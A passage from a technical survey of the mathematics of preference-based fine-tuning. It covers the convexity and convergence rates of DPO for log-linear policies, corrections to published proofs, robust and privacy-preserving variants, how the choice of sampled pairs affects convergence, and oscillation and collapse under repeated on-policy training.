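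Pipano and colleagues propose a loss, SquaredPO, that uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. Each log-ratio in the margin is then multiplied by β divided by π/π_ref, which grows as a response becomes less probable. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's outputs with the starting model's.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
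|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less probable on average under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

SquaredPO prevented the deterioration, though it barely improved on the starting model. Part of its stability may come from moving the policy less. The experiments used β = 0.01, at which DPO needs h = 460 to reach a margin of 4.6. SquaredPO reaches the same margin once the rejected response falls to 1% of its reference probability, even if the preferred response's probability does not change. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so a DPO run with a larger β would be a useful comparison.

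### When displacement is harmless

A response can win a comparison without being good. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0 and −1, labellers usually prefer B to C, yet the exact RLHF optimum at β = 1 lowers B from 0.333 to 0.245 because A has a higher reward. A policy that never lowered the preferred response in that pair could not reach the optimum. Displacement can also move probability between different wordings of the same answer, as it did between spellings of "Yes". Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

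Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that displacement can be part of learning. Preferred responses often start near the peaks of the reference policy's distribution. If the data reward many qualities at once, the policy may need to spread its probability more widely, which lowers those peaks. The paper supports this link with a qualitative argument and entropy estimates, one of which it flags as a possible outlier.

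They tested the idea with DPO-PG, a variant that raises the probability of preferred responses while keeping that of rejected ones from rising. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Mistral-7B won 19.6% of comparisons after training on one dataset with DPO-PG, and 18.5% to 23.4% after training on it with DPO, depending on β. With a second training dataset, the figures were 24.0% for DPO-PG and 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO. DPO-PG did better than DPO across eight question-answering benchmarks, most of which have a single correct answer.

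## 2024: convergence for log-linear policies

The DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies, even though these policies share parameters between responses, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Whether a minimum exists and how fast gradient descent converges depend on the data and on how large the margins become.

### The second derivative of the loss

One pair's loss is −log σ(m) with m = βh, and its gradient is −βσ(−m)∇h. Differentiating again with the product rule gives the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian:

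β²σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) ∇h∇hᵀ − βσ(−m) ∇²h

This formula holds for any twice-differentiable policy. The first term is the curvature of the log-sigmoid and is nonnegative in every direction. The second comes from the curvature of h and can have either sign. For instance, if a policy has one parameter t and h = t³, the loss log(1 + exp(−βt³)) has zero slope at t = 0 but keeps falling as t increases.

For a log-linear policy the softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

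h = θ·Δ − c

where Δ = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) is the difference in features and c = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) is a constant. Then ∇h = Δ and ∇²h = 0, so the second term vanishes. Writing σ′(m) for σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), the Hessian of the average loss over n pairs is

(β²/n) Σ_i σ′(m_i) Δ_iΔ_iᵀ

The second derivative of the loss along any direction v is a sum of the squares (v·Δ_i)² with nonnegative weights. The loss is therefore convex, and every stationary point is a global minimum.

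The same formula gives the smoothness constant. If every feature vector has length at most 1, then Δ has length at most 2. Since σ′ is at most ¼, the curvature is at most β² · ¼ · 4 = β². Gradient descent with step size 1/β² therefore never increases the loss.

### DPO as logistic regression

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use this structure to reduce DPO to logistic regression. Suppose the reference policy is also log-linear, with parameters θ_ref. Then c = θ_ref·Δ, and with

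u = β(θ − θ_ref)

the margin is u·Δ and the loss is log(1 + exp(−u·Δ)). This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, and β no longer appears in it. (If the reference policy is not log-linear, each pair keeps a constant offset of −βc.) Under the Bradley–Terry model with a realisable policy, the true value of u is β(θ* − θ_ref), where θ* are the parameters of the RLHF optimum. DPO in effect fits a linear reward u·ψ and converts it into the policy with parameters θ_ref + u/β.

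A step of size η on θ is a step of size β²η on u. If the step size is proportional to 1/β² and training starts at the reference policy, gradient descent produces the same sequence of margins for every β. β then affects only how far the policy moves to reach those margins.

### When the minimum exists and is unique

A minimum exists if and only if no direction in parameter space raises some margin without lowering another. Separable data violate this condition, and so do non-separable data that contain even one unanimous pair unrelated to the rest.

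If a minimum exists, it is unique when the feature differences span the whole parameter space. Otherwise, some nonzero direction v has v·Δ_i = 0 for every pair, and moving along v does not change the loss. Suppose the features measure politeness and length, but every comparison is between responses of equal length. The data then determine the weight on politeness but not the weight on length. Gradient descent leaves the weight on length at its starting value because every gradient is a linear combination of the Δ_i.

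Theorists usually guarantee a minimum by requiring θ to stay within a ball, ‖θ‖ ≤ B, where spanning feature differences again make it unique. For a ball, the earlier test for a constrained minimum on the boundary becomes

∇L(θ) = −νθ for some ν ≥ 0

For a convex loss, any boundary point that satisfies this equation minimizes the loss over the ball, although the gradient there may not be zero. The size of the gradient is therefore the wrong measure of progress. A suitable one is the distance from θ to the point reached by taking a gradient step and then moving to the nearest point in the ball, divided by the step size.

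For example, let two responses differ by 1 in a single feature, let 80% of labellers prefer the one with more of it, and let β = 0.1 and θ_ref = 0. Without the ball constraint, the minimum is at θ = 13.9. With B = 5, it is at θ = 5, where the margin is only 0.5 and the slope of the loss is still −0.018. The equation with ν is also the stationarity condition for L(θ) + (ν/2)‖θ‖², so a ball that changes the minimum acts like a penalty on θ. It pulls the policy towards θ = 0, the uniform distribution over responses, rather than towards the reference policy.

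If θ* and θ_ref both lie in the ball of radius B, they are at most 2B apart, so the largest reward difference the policy can express is 4βB. Halving β therefore requires doubling B to represent the same rewards.

### A theorem on projected gradient descent

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed gradient descent in this setting. They assume linear rewards between 0 and 1, features of length at most 1, and compared responses with different features. Each iteration takes a gradient step with a size of order 1/β², then projects θ to the nearest point in the ball. Their Theorem 5.3 states that after t steps

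‖θ_t − θ̂‖²_S ≤ O((1/β)(1 − β/n)^t)

where θ̂ minimises the empirical loss over the ball. The norm on the left depends on the data through S, the average of Δ_iΔ_iᵀ:

‖v‖²_S = (1/n) Σ_i (v·Δ_i)²

Applied to θ_t − θ̂, this is the mean squared error in h over the training pairs, so it is unaffected by parameter errors in directions that don't change h on any of those pairs.

The proof bounds the smoothness constant and argues that the loss satisfies the PL condition. It then applies a result of Karimi and colleagues to show that the loss converges geometrically. Finally, it uses the curvature of the loss to show that a small gap in loss implies a small error in h.

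The O-notation hides large constants. Let a = 2β(B + J), where J is β times the largest absolute difference between the reference log-probabilities of two compared responses, and let ξ be the smallest ‖Δ_i‖². The appendix gives

smoothness constant: β² e^a

PL constant: (β/n) ξ e^(−3a) (1 + e^(−a)) / (1 + e^a)²

Each step multiplies the gap in loss by at most 1 minus the ratio of the second constant to the first. For large a, that ratio is about ξ e^(−6a)/(βn), so the guaranteed speed falls exponentially as βB grows. With β = B = ξ = 1, J = 0 and 10,000 pairs, the gap is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of e only every 1.8 billion steps.

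These constants also do not give the stated rate, because their ratio contains 1/(βn) where the theorem has β/n. The preceding line of the proof has β² where the PL constant has β, and using β² in the constant would give 1/n.

### Where the factor 1/n comes from

Let w_i be the sigmoid weight of pair i. The squared length of the gradient is

(β²/n²) [Σ_i w_i²‖Δ_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j Δ_i·Δ_j]

To bound this from below, Nika and colleagues keep only the first sum because, they say, every quantity is non-negative. That sum has n terms, so dividing by n² leaves a bound of order 1/n. But the inner products Δ_i·Δ_j in the second sum can be negative. If the data consist of one pair listed twice with opposite labels, then Δ₂ = −Δ₁. At a margin of zero, the first sum contributes β²‖Δ₁‖²/8 and the second cancels it, so the gradient is zero and the claimed lower bound is false. The bound also fails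 at any minimum inside the ball, since the gradient is zero there too.

More data should not slow gradient descent in this way. Copying every pair in a dataset doubles n but leaves the average loss and its gradient unchanged, so gradient descent takes the same path. The factor of β in the rate is equally doubtful. With a step size proportional to 1/β² and no ball constraint, the margins follow the same path for every β.

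The proof has a second gap, at the boundary of the ball. Projected gradient descent requires a version of PL adapted to constraints, called proximal PL. Nika and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent. This is correct inside the ball but not on its boundary, where the gradient can be nonzero at the minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their 2016 work, warn that proximal PL can be hard to verify. They also note that the sum of two PL functions need not satisfy PL, so checking the condition for each preference pair separately would not be enough. However, they give a sufficient condition that applies here, which is that the smooth part of the objective is strongly convex. For a loss like this one, that means its curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction.

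### A repaired rate

When the feature differences span the space, the Hessian formula supplies this curvature. Let κ be the smallest value of σ′(m_i) for any pair and any θ in the ball, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of S, which is the smallest average of (v·Δ_i)² over directions v of length 1. The curvature then lies between β²κλ and β² everywhere in the ball. The standard theorem for strongly convex functions gives, for projected gradient descent with step size 1/β²,

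‖θ_t − θ̂‖² ≤ (1 − κλ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖²

The factors of β² cancel, and n no longer appears. If the pairs come from a fixed distribution, λ settles near a constant as the dataset grows. The dimension still matters because the eigenvalues of S sum to at most 4, so with d features λ is at most 4/d.

In the earlier example with β = B = 1 and J = 0, margins lie between −2 and 2, so κ = σ′(2) ≈ 0.105. If λ = 0.01, the squared error shrinks by a factor of e about every 950 steps. Nika and colleagues are therefore right that convergence is geometric under this coverage condition, but their proof and constants are incorrect.

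If the feature differences do not span the space, λ is zero and this bound is useless. Convexity alone still guarantees that after t steps the loss is within 2β²B²/t of its minimum over the ball. With βB = 1, the loss is within 0.001 of that minimum after 2,000 steps. This guarantee on the loss has no exponential constants, which appear only in bounds on the parameter error.

### How large margins flatten the loss

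The constant κ is small when the ball allows large margins, because σ′(m) falls roughly as e^(−|m|). The last column of the table lists the margins whose expected loss on a single pair is within 0.0001 of the minimum, assuming labellers' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the reward difference in the first column.

| True margin | Chance that labellers prefer the better response | Curvature σ′(m) | Margins within 0.0001 of the lowest loss |
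|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 1.96 to 2.04 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 4.83 to 5.18 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 8.4 to 13.2 |

At a margin of 10 the curvature is about 5,500 times lower than at zero, so a wide range of margins gives a nearly minimal loss. The differences between these margins may have a negligible effect on the compared pair, since at β = 0.1 any margin in the last row makes the rejected response extremely rare. But the loss does not determine the parameters precisely, and the same parameters also set the probabilities of other responses.

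Nika and colleagues study a less extreme setting, with rewards between 0 and 1. No response can then beat another more than 73% of the time, and the true margins never exceed 1, where σ′ is 0.197. The exponentially small constants come from the worst points in the ball, which gradient descent may never reach. Once it is close to a minimum with small margins, it converges at a rate that depends on the curvature there. This argument does not apply to preference data with near-unanimous labels, because the true margins are then large.

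### Optimisation error and statistical error

Even the exact minimiser θ̂ differs from θ*, because the dataset is finite. Gradient descent reduces the optimisation error (the distance from θ_t to θ̂), but only more or better data can reduce the statistical error (the distance from θ̂ to θ*).

For a log-linear policy with d_P features, Nika and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the RLHF objective by a term of order d_P/(βn), multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the features. The bound follows from the reduction to logistic regression, in which the squared error in u is of order d_P/n. Since θ = θ_ref + u/β, the squared error in θ is of order d_P/(β²n). The loss in the RLHF objective is β KL(π ‖ π*), and for similar log-linear policies this divergence is at most proportional to the squared distance between their parameters. Multiplying by β gives d_P/(βn).

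With 100 features, 10,000 pairs and β = 0.1, this is 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Optimising to a much finer precision would mostly fit noise in the labels.

Nika and colleagues compare this with a bound of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF, where d_R is the number of reward features. If the reward model uses the same features as the policy, the reference policy is log-linear, and neither norm limit is active, both methods fit the same logistic regression and return the same policy. In that case, the bounds differ only because the analyses do. RLHF can have a statistical advantage when the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

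### Stochastic gradients

Convexity also simplifies the analysis of SGD. The gradient for a single pair has length at most 2β. With a suitable constant step size, projected SGD using one random pair per step brings the expected loss of the averaged iterates within 4βB/√k of the minimum after k steps. If the feature differences span the space, the loss is strongly convex. The expected loss is then within 8/(κλk) of the minimum, a faster rate, if the step sizes shrink and the average gives later iterates more weight.

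The faster rate gives a better bound only after many steps. In the example with βB = 1, κ = 0.105 and λ = 0.01, the two bounds are 4/√k and about 7,600/k, and the second becomes smaller only after 3.6 million steps.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) extended such guarantees to a version of DPO designed to handle a change in the data. It minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within total variation distance ρ of the training distribution. Total variation is roughly the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For log-linear policies, the loss is convex under every distribution, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the robust loss is convex too.

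The algorithm draws a batch of b pairs and finds the weights, within distance ρ of equal weights, that make the batch's loss largest. It then takes a projected step along the weighted gradient and returns the average of all iterates. The theorem guarantees an expected robust loss within order ε of the minimum after about 1/ε² steps, if b is also of order 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many steps on batches 100 times as large, or 10,000 times as many sampled pairs.

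Ordinary DPO does not need large batches, because a batch's gradient is correct on average whatever its size. But the worst case within a batch is a biased estimate of the worst case over the whole distribution, and taking more steps does not reduce the bias. With a batch of one pair, for example, there is nothing to reweight, so the algorithm would minimise the ordinary DPO loss. For the corresponding problem of fitting a reward model, Mandal and colleagues bound the bias by order √(log b / b), where b is the batch size, and their proof for DPO is very similar.

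The paper also tests the method on neural models, which the theorem does not cover. With Gemma-2B and 400,000 training pairs, the score on MT-Bench rose from 61.1 for DPO to 64.4 at ρ = 0.4. On HHH-Alignment, a second test set from outside the training distribution, it rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at ρ = 0.8 but fell to 64.5 at ρ = 1, which allows any reweighting. Scores on the training distribution rose from 60.9 to 64.5. Protection against a shift in the data would not explain this gain, so the extra weight on hard pairs may help in some other way.

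Robustness can also reduce statistical precision. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures changes in the distribution with the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability moves. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues assume that feature differences span the space under every distribution the method guards against. Their bound on the parameter error falls as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

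The slower rate may come from the proof. For the robust losses, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues show that the empirical loss is accurate to order n^(−1/2), then use strong convexity to turn this into a bound on the squared parameter error. For ordinary DPO, they work with the gradient at the true parameters, which gives a sharper result. They describe a better rate for robust DPO as an open question.

### Noisy and private labels

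Some datasets contain deliberate errors. To protect labellers' privacy, a system can reverse each label at random with a known probability q before anyone else sees it. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by replacing a reported label of 1 or 0 with

(label − q)/(1 − 2q)

which equals the original label on average. With q = 0.1, the two values become 1.125 and −0.125. The label multiplies u·Δ in the logistic loss, so the correction adds only a linear term and leaves the Hessian unchanged. The loss is still convex and β²-smooth in θ, and the rates for projected gradient descent carry over.

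The ball becomes more important, however. For a pair whose reported label is always the same, the corrected loss at q = 0.1 is

log(1 + e^(−m)) − 0.125m

which falls without limit as m grows. Label smoothing instead adds a positive multiple of m. The signs differ because the privacy correction assumes that the original labels agreed even more than the reported ones.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the reward lost by the exact minimiser over the ball shrinks as 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/4) in earlier work. Privacy multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − 2q), which is 1.25 at q = 0.1 and 5 at q = 0.4. The bound also has σ′(βB) in its denominator, so it too grows exponentially with βB.

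An adversary may also change a share α of the labels after inspecting the data, which adds an error of order √α that does not shrink as the dataset grows. If the adversary acts after the random reversals, the factor of 1/(1 − 2q) multiplies this error too, because the correction magnifies each altered label. This amplification does not occur if the adversary acts before the reversals.

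## 2024 to 2026: how the choice of compared pairs changes the rate and the limit

The convergence rates for log-linear policies take the compared pairs as given. But developers choose which responses labellers compare, and this choice affects how fast training converges. When labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice also affects which policy training converges to. The sharpest results are for tabular policies, which are log-linear and therefore have a convex DPO loss.

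### Smoothness in logits and in probabilities

For a tabular policy, the feature difference Δ of a pair has one entry of +1 and one of −1, so its squared length is 2. The curvature of the loss is therefore at most β² · ¼ · 2 = β²/2 by the Hessian formula, whichever pairs the data contain. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* gives a smoothness constant of 4β², which is valid but eight times larger than necessary.

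Nika and colleagues state instead that the gradient and Hessian of the tabular loss are unbounded. The two results are compatible if Nika and colleagues treat the probabilities as the parameters, as their proof appears to do. Derivatives with respect to probabilities can grow without limit, as in the calculation by Yan and colleagues, while the gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded. For example, with β = 0.1, a sigmoid weight of ½ and a preferred response whose probability is one in a million, the derivative of a pair's loss with respect to that probability is −50,000, but the gradient with respect to the logits has a length of 0.07.

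*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* uses its smoothness constant to derive a bound on the smallest gradient norm that SGD reaches. The bound decreases as β decreases, and the paper concludes that a smaller β speeds up convergence. But with a small β even the untrained reference policy is nearly stationary, so the bound does not show that a smaller β brings the policy closer to the optimum any sooner.

### Uniform sampling converges geometrically

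Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, measured progress by the error in the margins. For responses y and y′ to a single prompt, let

δ(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) − m(y, y′)

be the true difference in reward minus the policy's margin. If δ is zero for every pair, the policy is the RLHF optimum.

They first assume that training has the exact gradient of the population loss. There are N responses with rewards between 0 and 1, labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training starts at the reference policy. Both responses in each pair come from the uniform distribution. With a step size of 1/(β²N), and the loss scaled so that a pair's weight does not depend on N, one step changes the error to

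δ(y, y′) − (4/N) Σ_z [g(y, z) − g(y′, z)]

where g(y, z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)) − σ(m(y, z)) is the true preference probability minus the predicted one.

If the sigmoid were a straight line with slope ¼, g would equal δ/4 and the sum would equal Nδ(y, y′)/4, so a single step would remove the whole error. The real sigmoid flattens away from zero, so g is usually smaller than δ/4 and some error remains. Shi et al. prove that after T steps every error is at most 0.588^T in size. Their proof depends on the narrow range of rewards and gives no guarantee once margins can exceed about 1.76, which corresponds to a preference probability of 85%.

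They also prove that uniform sampling cannot do better than a geometric rate in general. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1. Near the optimum, the three pairs have different curvatures, σ′(1/3), σ′(2/3) and σ′(1). A step of size 1/(β²N) multiplies the error by about 0.06 in one direction and 0.17 in another. Changing the step size can make one of these factors zero but not both. (With only two responses there is a single factor, so a well-chosen step size would remove it.)

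### Samplers that cancel the linear error

The remedy is to compare pairs more often where the sigmoid is flatter. A Taylor expansion of the gap gives

g(y, z) = σ′(m(y, z)) δ(y, z) + a remainder of order δ²

If the sampler draws each pair with a frequency proportional to 1/σ′(m), the factor σ′ cancels and every pair contributes δ(y, z) plus a remainder. The sum over z of the differences δ(y, z) − δ(y′, z) is Nδ(y, y′). With the chosen step size, this term exactly cancels the current error and leaves only the remainders, so the new error is at most a constant times the square of the old one.

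A simple mixture produces the required frequencies, because

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z)

The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response comes from a distribution that favours high rewards and the other from one that favours low rewards. Shi and colleagues analyse two versions. DPO-Mix-R uses the true reward, which is normally unknown, and guarantees errors of at most 0.5^(2^T − 1) after T steps. DPO-Mix-P uses the policy's implicit reward instead, and guarantees 0.611^(2^T − 1). These bounds guarantee that every error is below one in a million after five steps with either mixture, compared with 27 steps with uniform sampling.

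With two responses, DPO-Mix-P is Newton's method for solving σ(m) = p, where p is the true preference probability. If the rewards differ by 1, the errors are as follows.

| Step | Uniform sampling | DPO-Mix-P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The limit on rewards matters for the mixtures too. If the two rewards differed by 5, the first step of DPO-Mix-R would move the margin from 0 to 74, because the step divides the gap in preference probability by the very small curvature at the optimum.

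*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* also recommends pairs with large margins, on the grounds that their low curvature tightens its bound on the gradient. But its supporting theorem multiplies the frequency of such pairs under uniform sampling by a factor below 1, which makes them rarer and loosens the bound.

### Noise and language models

Real training estimates the gradient from a sample. Suppose that, in suitable units, each entry of the gradient has random noise of scale s < 1/576. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO-Mix-R then reaches a root-mean-square error of at most 14s within log₂(1/s) steps. For s = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after nine steps. DPO-Mix-P has the same guarantee if it discards some pairs whose margins exceed 1 in absolute value, which stops very large margins from dominating the sample. Shi and colleagues don't prove a guarantee for uniform sampling with noise, or prove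 that it does worse, so the theoretical advantage of the mixtures holds only for exact gradients. In simulations with 20 responses, the mixtures did better with and without noise.

Uniform sampling is impractical for a language model because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish. It is also wasteful, because the shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most the average of δ(y, y′) when y comes from the optimal policy and y′ from the current policy π, so errors on responses that neither policy produces do not matter. The practical version replaces the uniform distribution with π. In some pairs, both responses come from π. In the rest, one comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) π_ref^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) π_ref^(1/2). Combining the logits of π and π_ref at each token approximates these two distributions.

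They tested this over three rounds of training, with a 7-billion-parameter model on SafeRLHF and a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of general prompts. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Source of the two responses | SafeRLHF | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | 78.7% | 82.1% |
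| Mixture from Shi and colleagues | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The experiments are better evidence for sampling from the current policy than for the cancellation. The mixture beats standard DPO by 7.4 points on SafeRLHF and 5.4 on the general prompts, but sampling from the current policy accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points. The remaining 0.9 points on the general prompts are smaller than the variation between random seeds. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, which favours any method that fits that model closely. The mixing proportions also differed from the theory. The paper's formula calls for 96% tilted pairs on SafeRLHF and 61% on the general prompts, but the experiments used 70% and 100%.

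### Why fresh samples need fewer labels

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of fresh samples in terms of the number of labels. It studies log-linear policies under the Bradley–Terry model. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates n pairs of responses, labellers compare the two responses in each pair, and training exactly minimises the DPO loss on this new batch. The reference policy stays the same in every round.

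Their analysis relies on a measure of coverage. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of responses that π generates, averaged over prompts. If π rarely varies some feature, its comparisons provide little information about that feature's weight. The coverage coefficient of π is the smallest C for which C·V(π) is at least V(π*) in every direction, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. Let C(r) be the largest coefficient of any policy whose parameters lie within a distance r of the optimal ones. C(r) is at most e^(2r) and may be much smaller.

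If the current parameters are within r_k of the optimum, then with high probability the next ones are within r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² = c · C(r_k)/n

and c depends on β, the number of features and other constants. A better policy provides better coverage, which makes the next estimate more accurate, which improves coverage again. If the batch is large enough for the first update to reduce the error, the error then shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor that the batch size determines.

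Let R be the largest parameter distance that the theory allows, let C = C(R), and suppose that β is of order 1/R, which keeps rewards bounded. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed for a parameter error of ε is

- C/ε² for any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy, in the worst case
- the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε) for on-policy DPO, over about log(R/ε) rounds

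With R = 5 and C = 10,000, these are about 1 million and 39,000 for ε = 0.1, and about 100 million and 250,000 for ε = 0.01. On-policy DPO still needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² when ε is small, but the coverage coefficient no longer multiplies the 1/ε² term.

The result requires two assumptions about coverage. V(π*) must have no eigenvalue below some λ > 0, so the optimal policy has to vary every feature. The square root of C(r) must also be convex in r, or close to it, although one can always replace C(r) with the bound e^(2r), which satisfies this condition. The size of the first batch must be of order C in any case, so fresh sampling cannot make up for an initial policy that almost never produces useful responses. If the initial policy already covers the optimum well, C is close to 1 and the advantage of fresh sampling disappears.

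The constants are also very large. With ten features, βR = 1 and the best possible λ, halving the error each round requires a batch more than a million times C. The theorem therefore describes how the two approaches scale, but practitioners cannot use it to choose a batch size.

Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose a sampler that avoids the dependence on C. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make every feature difference easy to estimate. With d features, two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² labels are then enough. The sampler requires solving a design problem for every prompt, which is a serious obstacle for language models.

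### Without the Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, every sampler that compares all the responses leads to the same tabular optimum, because one policy has the right margin for every pair. For general preferences no such policy exists, so DPO trades off the errors on different pairs.

Let P(y, z) be the probability that labellers prefer y to z, and suppose that a fixed sampler draws both responses independently from a distribution μ that gives every response a positive probability. If no preference is unanimous, the population contains both labels for every pair, so the tabular loss has a minimum, which only one policy attains. At that policy the gradient is zero, which means that for every response y

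Σ_z μ(z) [P(y, z) − σ(m(y, z))] = 0

So each response's predicted average win rate against the sampler equals its true one. The individual margins may all be wrong.

The optimum depends on the sampler μ. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy is uniform if the sampler is uniform. If the sampler draws A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.57, A 0.29 and B 0.14. C gets the highest probability because it is usually compared with A, which it usually beats.

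A response's predicted win rate rises with its implicit reward, so tabular DPO always ranks implicit rewards by average win rate against the sampler. IPO produces the same ranking, because its optimum adds the win rate divided by τ to each reference log-probability. Even without cycles, the top-ranked response can lose most comparisons with another response. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, both methods rank B first. They rank A first only if it makes up more than about 96% of the sampled responses, with the rest split evenly between B and C.

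Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed sampler ensures that IPO gives the top rank to a response that beats all others for every set of preferences, though for each set some sampler does. Every sampler preserves the ranking if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when labellers prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of those. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition.

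### A stationary point is not a fixed point

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest policy to generate new pairs and sometimes also as the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this with two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and α. In round t, the sampler mixes the current policy π_t, with weight λ, and a fixed distribution, with weight 1 − λ. The reference is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so it equals π_ref when α = 0 and the current policy when α = 1.

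The loss now changes every round, because the sampler determines how much each pair counts and the reference enters every margin. If training minimises each loss exactly, π_{t+1} is a stationary point of the loss for round t. The condition for a fixed point of the whole process is stricter, because the policy must minimise the loss defined by its own samples and its own reference. The policies can therefore fail to converge even if every round ends with a zero gradient.

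For tabular DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, the process has an exact solution. The sampler does not affect the optimum, so each round gives

log π_{t+1} = α log π_t + (1 − α) log π_ref + r/β + a constant

If α = 0, the first round reaches the RLHF optimum and later rounds stay there. If α is between 0 and 1, the policy converges to the RLHF optimum for a smaller coefficient, β(1 − α). For example, β = 0.1 and α = 0.9 give a coefficient of 0.01.

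If α = 1, no policy that gives every response positive probability is a fixed point unless all rewards are equal. After K rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/β), so as K grows it concentrates on the response with the highest reward. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, the best response has probability 0.665 after one round, 0.867 after two and 0.993 after five. Kim, Yun and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the original reference throughout on-policy DPO.

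### Oscillation

Suppose preferences are cyclic, so that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Sampling pairs from the current policy can then prevent convergence, even if the reference is fixed. A policy that favours A generates many comparisons with A, which C tends to win, so the next policy favours C. In the same way, the policy then shifts towards B and back towards A.

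Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO with three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a. When the reference and the fixed part of the sampler are uniform, the uniform policy is a fixed point, but it is unstable if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

Policies that start near it then keep circling and do not converge to it. For DPO, linearising the optimality condition around the uniform policy gives the same expression with τ replaced by β/4:

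α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

When preferences form a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next 73% of the time, DPO with a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling has an unstable fixed point for β below about 0.53. At the common setting of β = 0.1, even a cycle of 55% preferences makes the fixed point unstable. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, because the theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, which exclude cycles.

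For IPO, Chen and colleagues also prove that the process converges to a unique fixed point from any starting policy, whatever the preferences, if

α + (λ/2τ) ‖P − ½‖ < 1

where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of values P(y, z) − ½ can stretch a vector. In the 73% cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1, this guarantees convergence for τ above 0.20, while the fixed point is unstable for τ below 0.13. The two theorems leave the range in between open. Sampling less from the current policy, increasing τ and anchoring the reference more firmly all make the condition easier to meet.

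### Collapse

Strongly transitive preferences cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if α = 1 and each response is strictly stronger than the next against at least one opponent, repeated IPO eventually puts all probability on the top response, even though a single round keeps the policy near its reference. If α is below 1, other responses keep some probability, but the effective coefficient at a fixed point is τ(1 − α), so the policy can still be extremely concentrated.

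Their lower bound on the top response's probability increases with λ(1 − λ)/(τ(1 − α)). They conclude that more on-policy sampling worsens the collapse, but λ(1 − λ) decreases once λ exceeds ½, so the bound supports their conclusion only for λ up to ½.

Chen and colleagues prove the theorems in their main text for IPO and report the same qualitative conclusions for DPO in an appendix. The DPO analysis is harder because an implicit function of the preferences and the sampler replaces the win rate.

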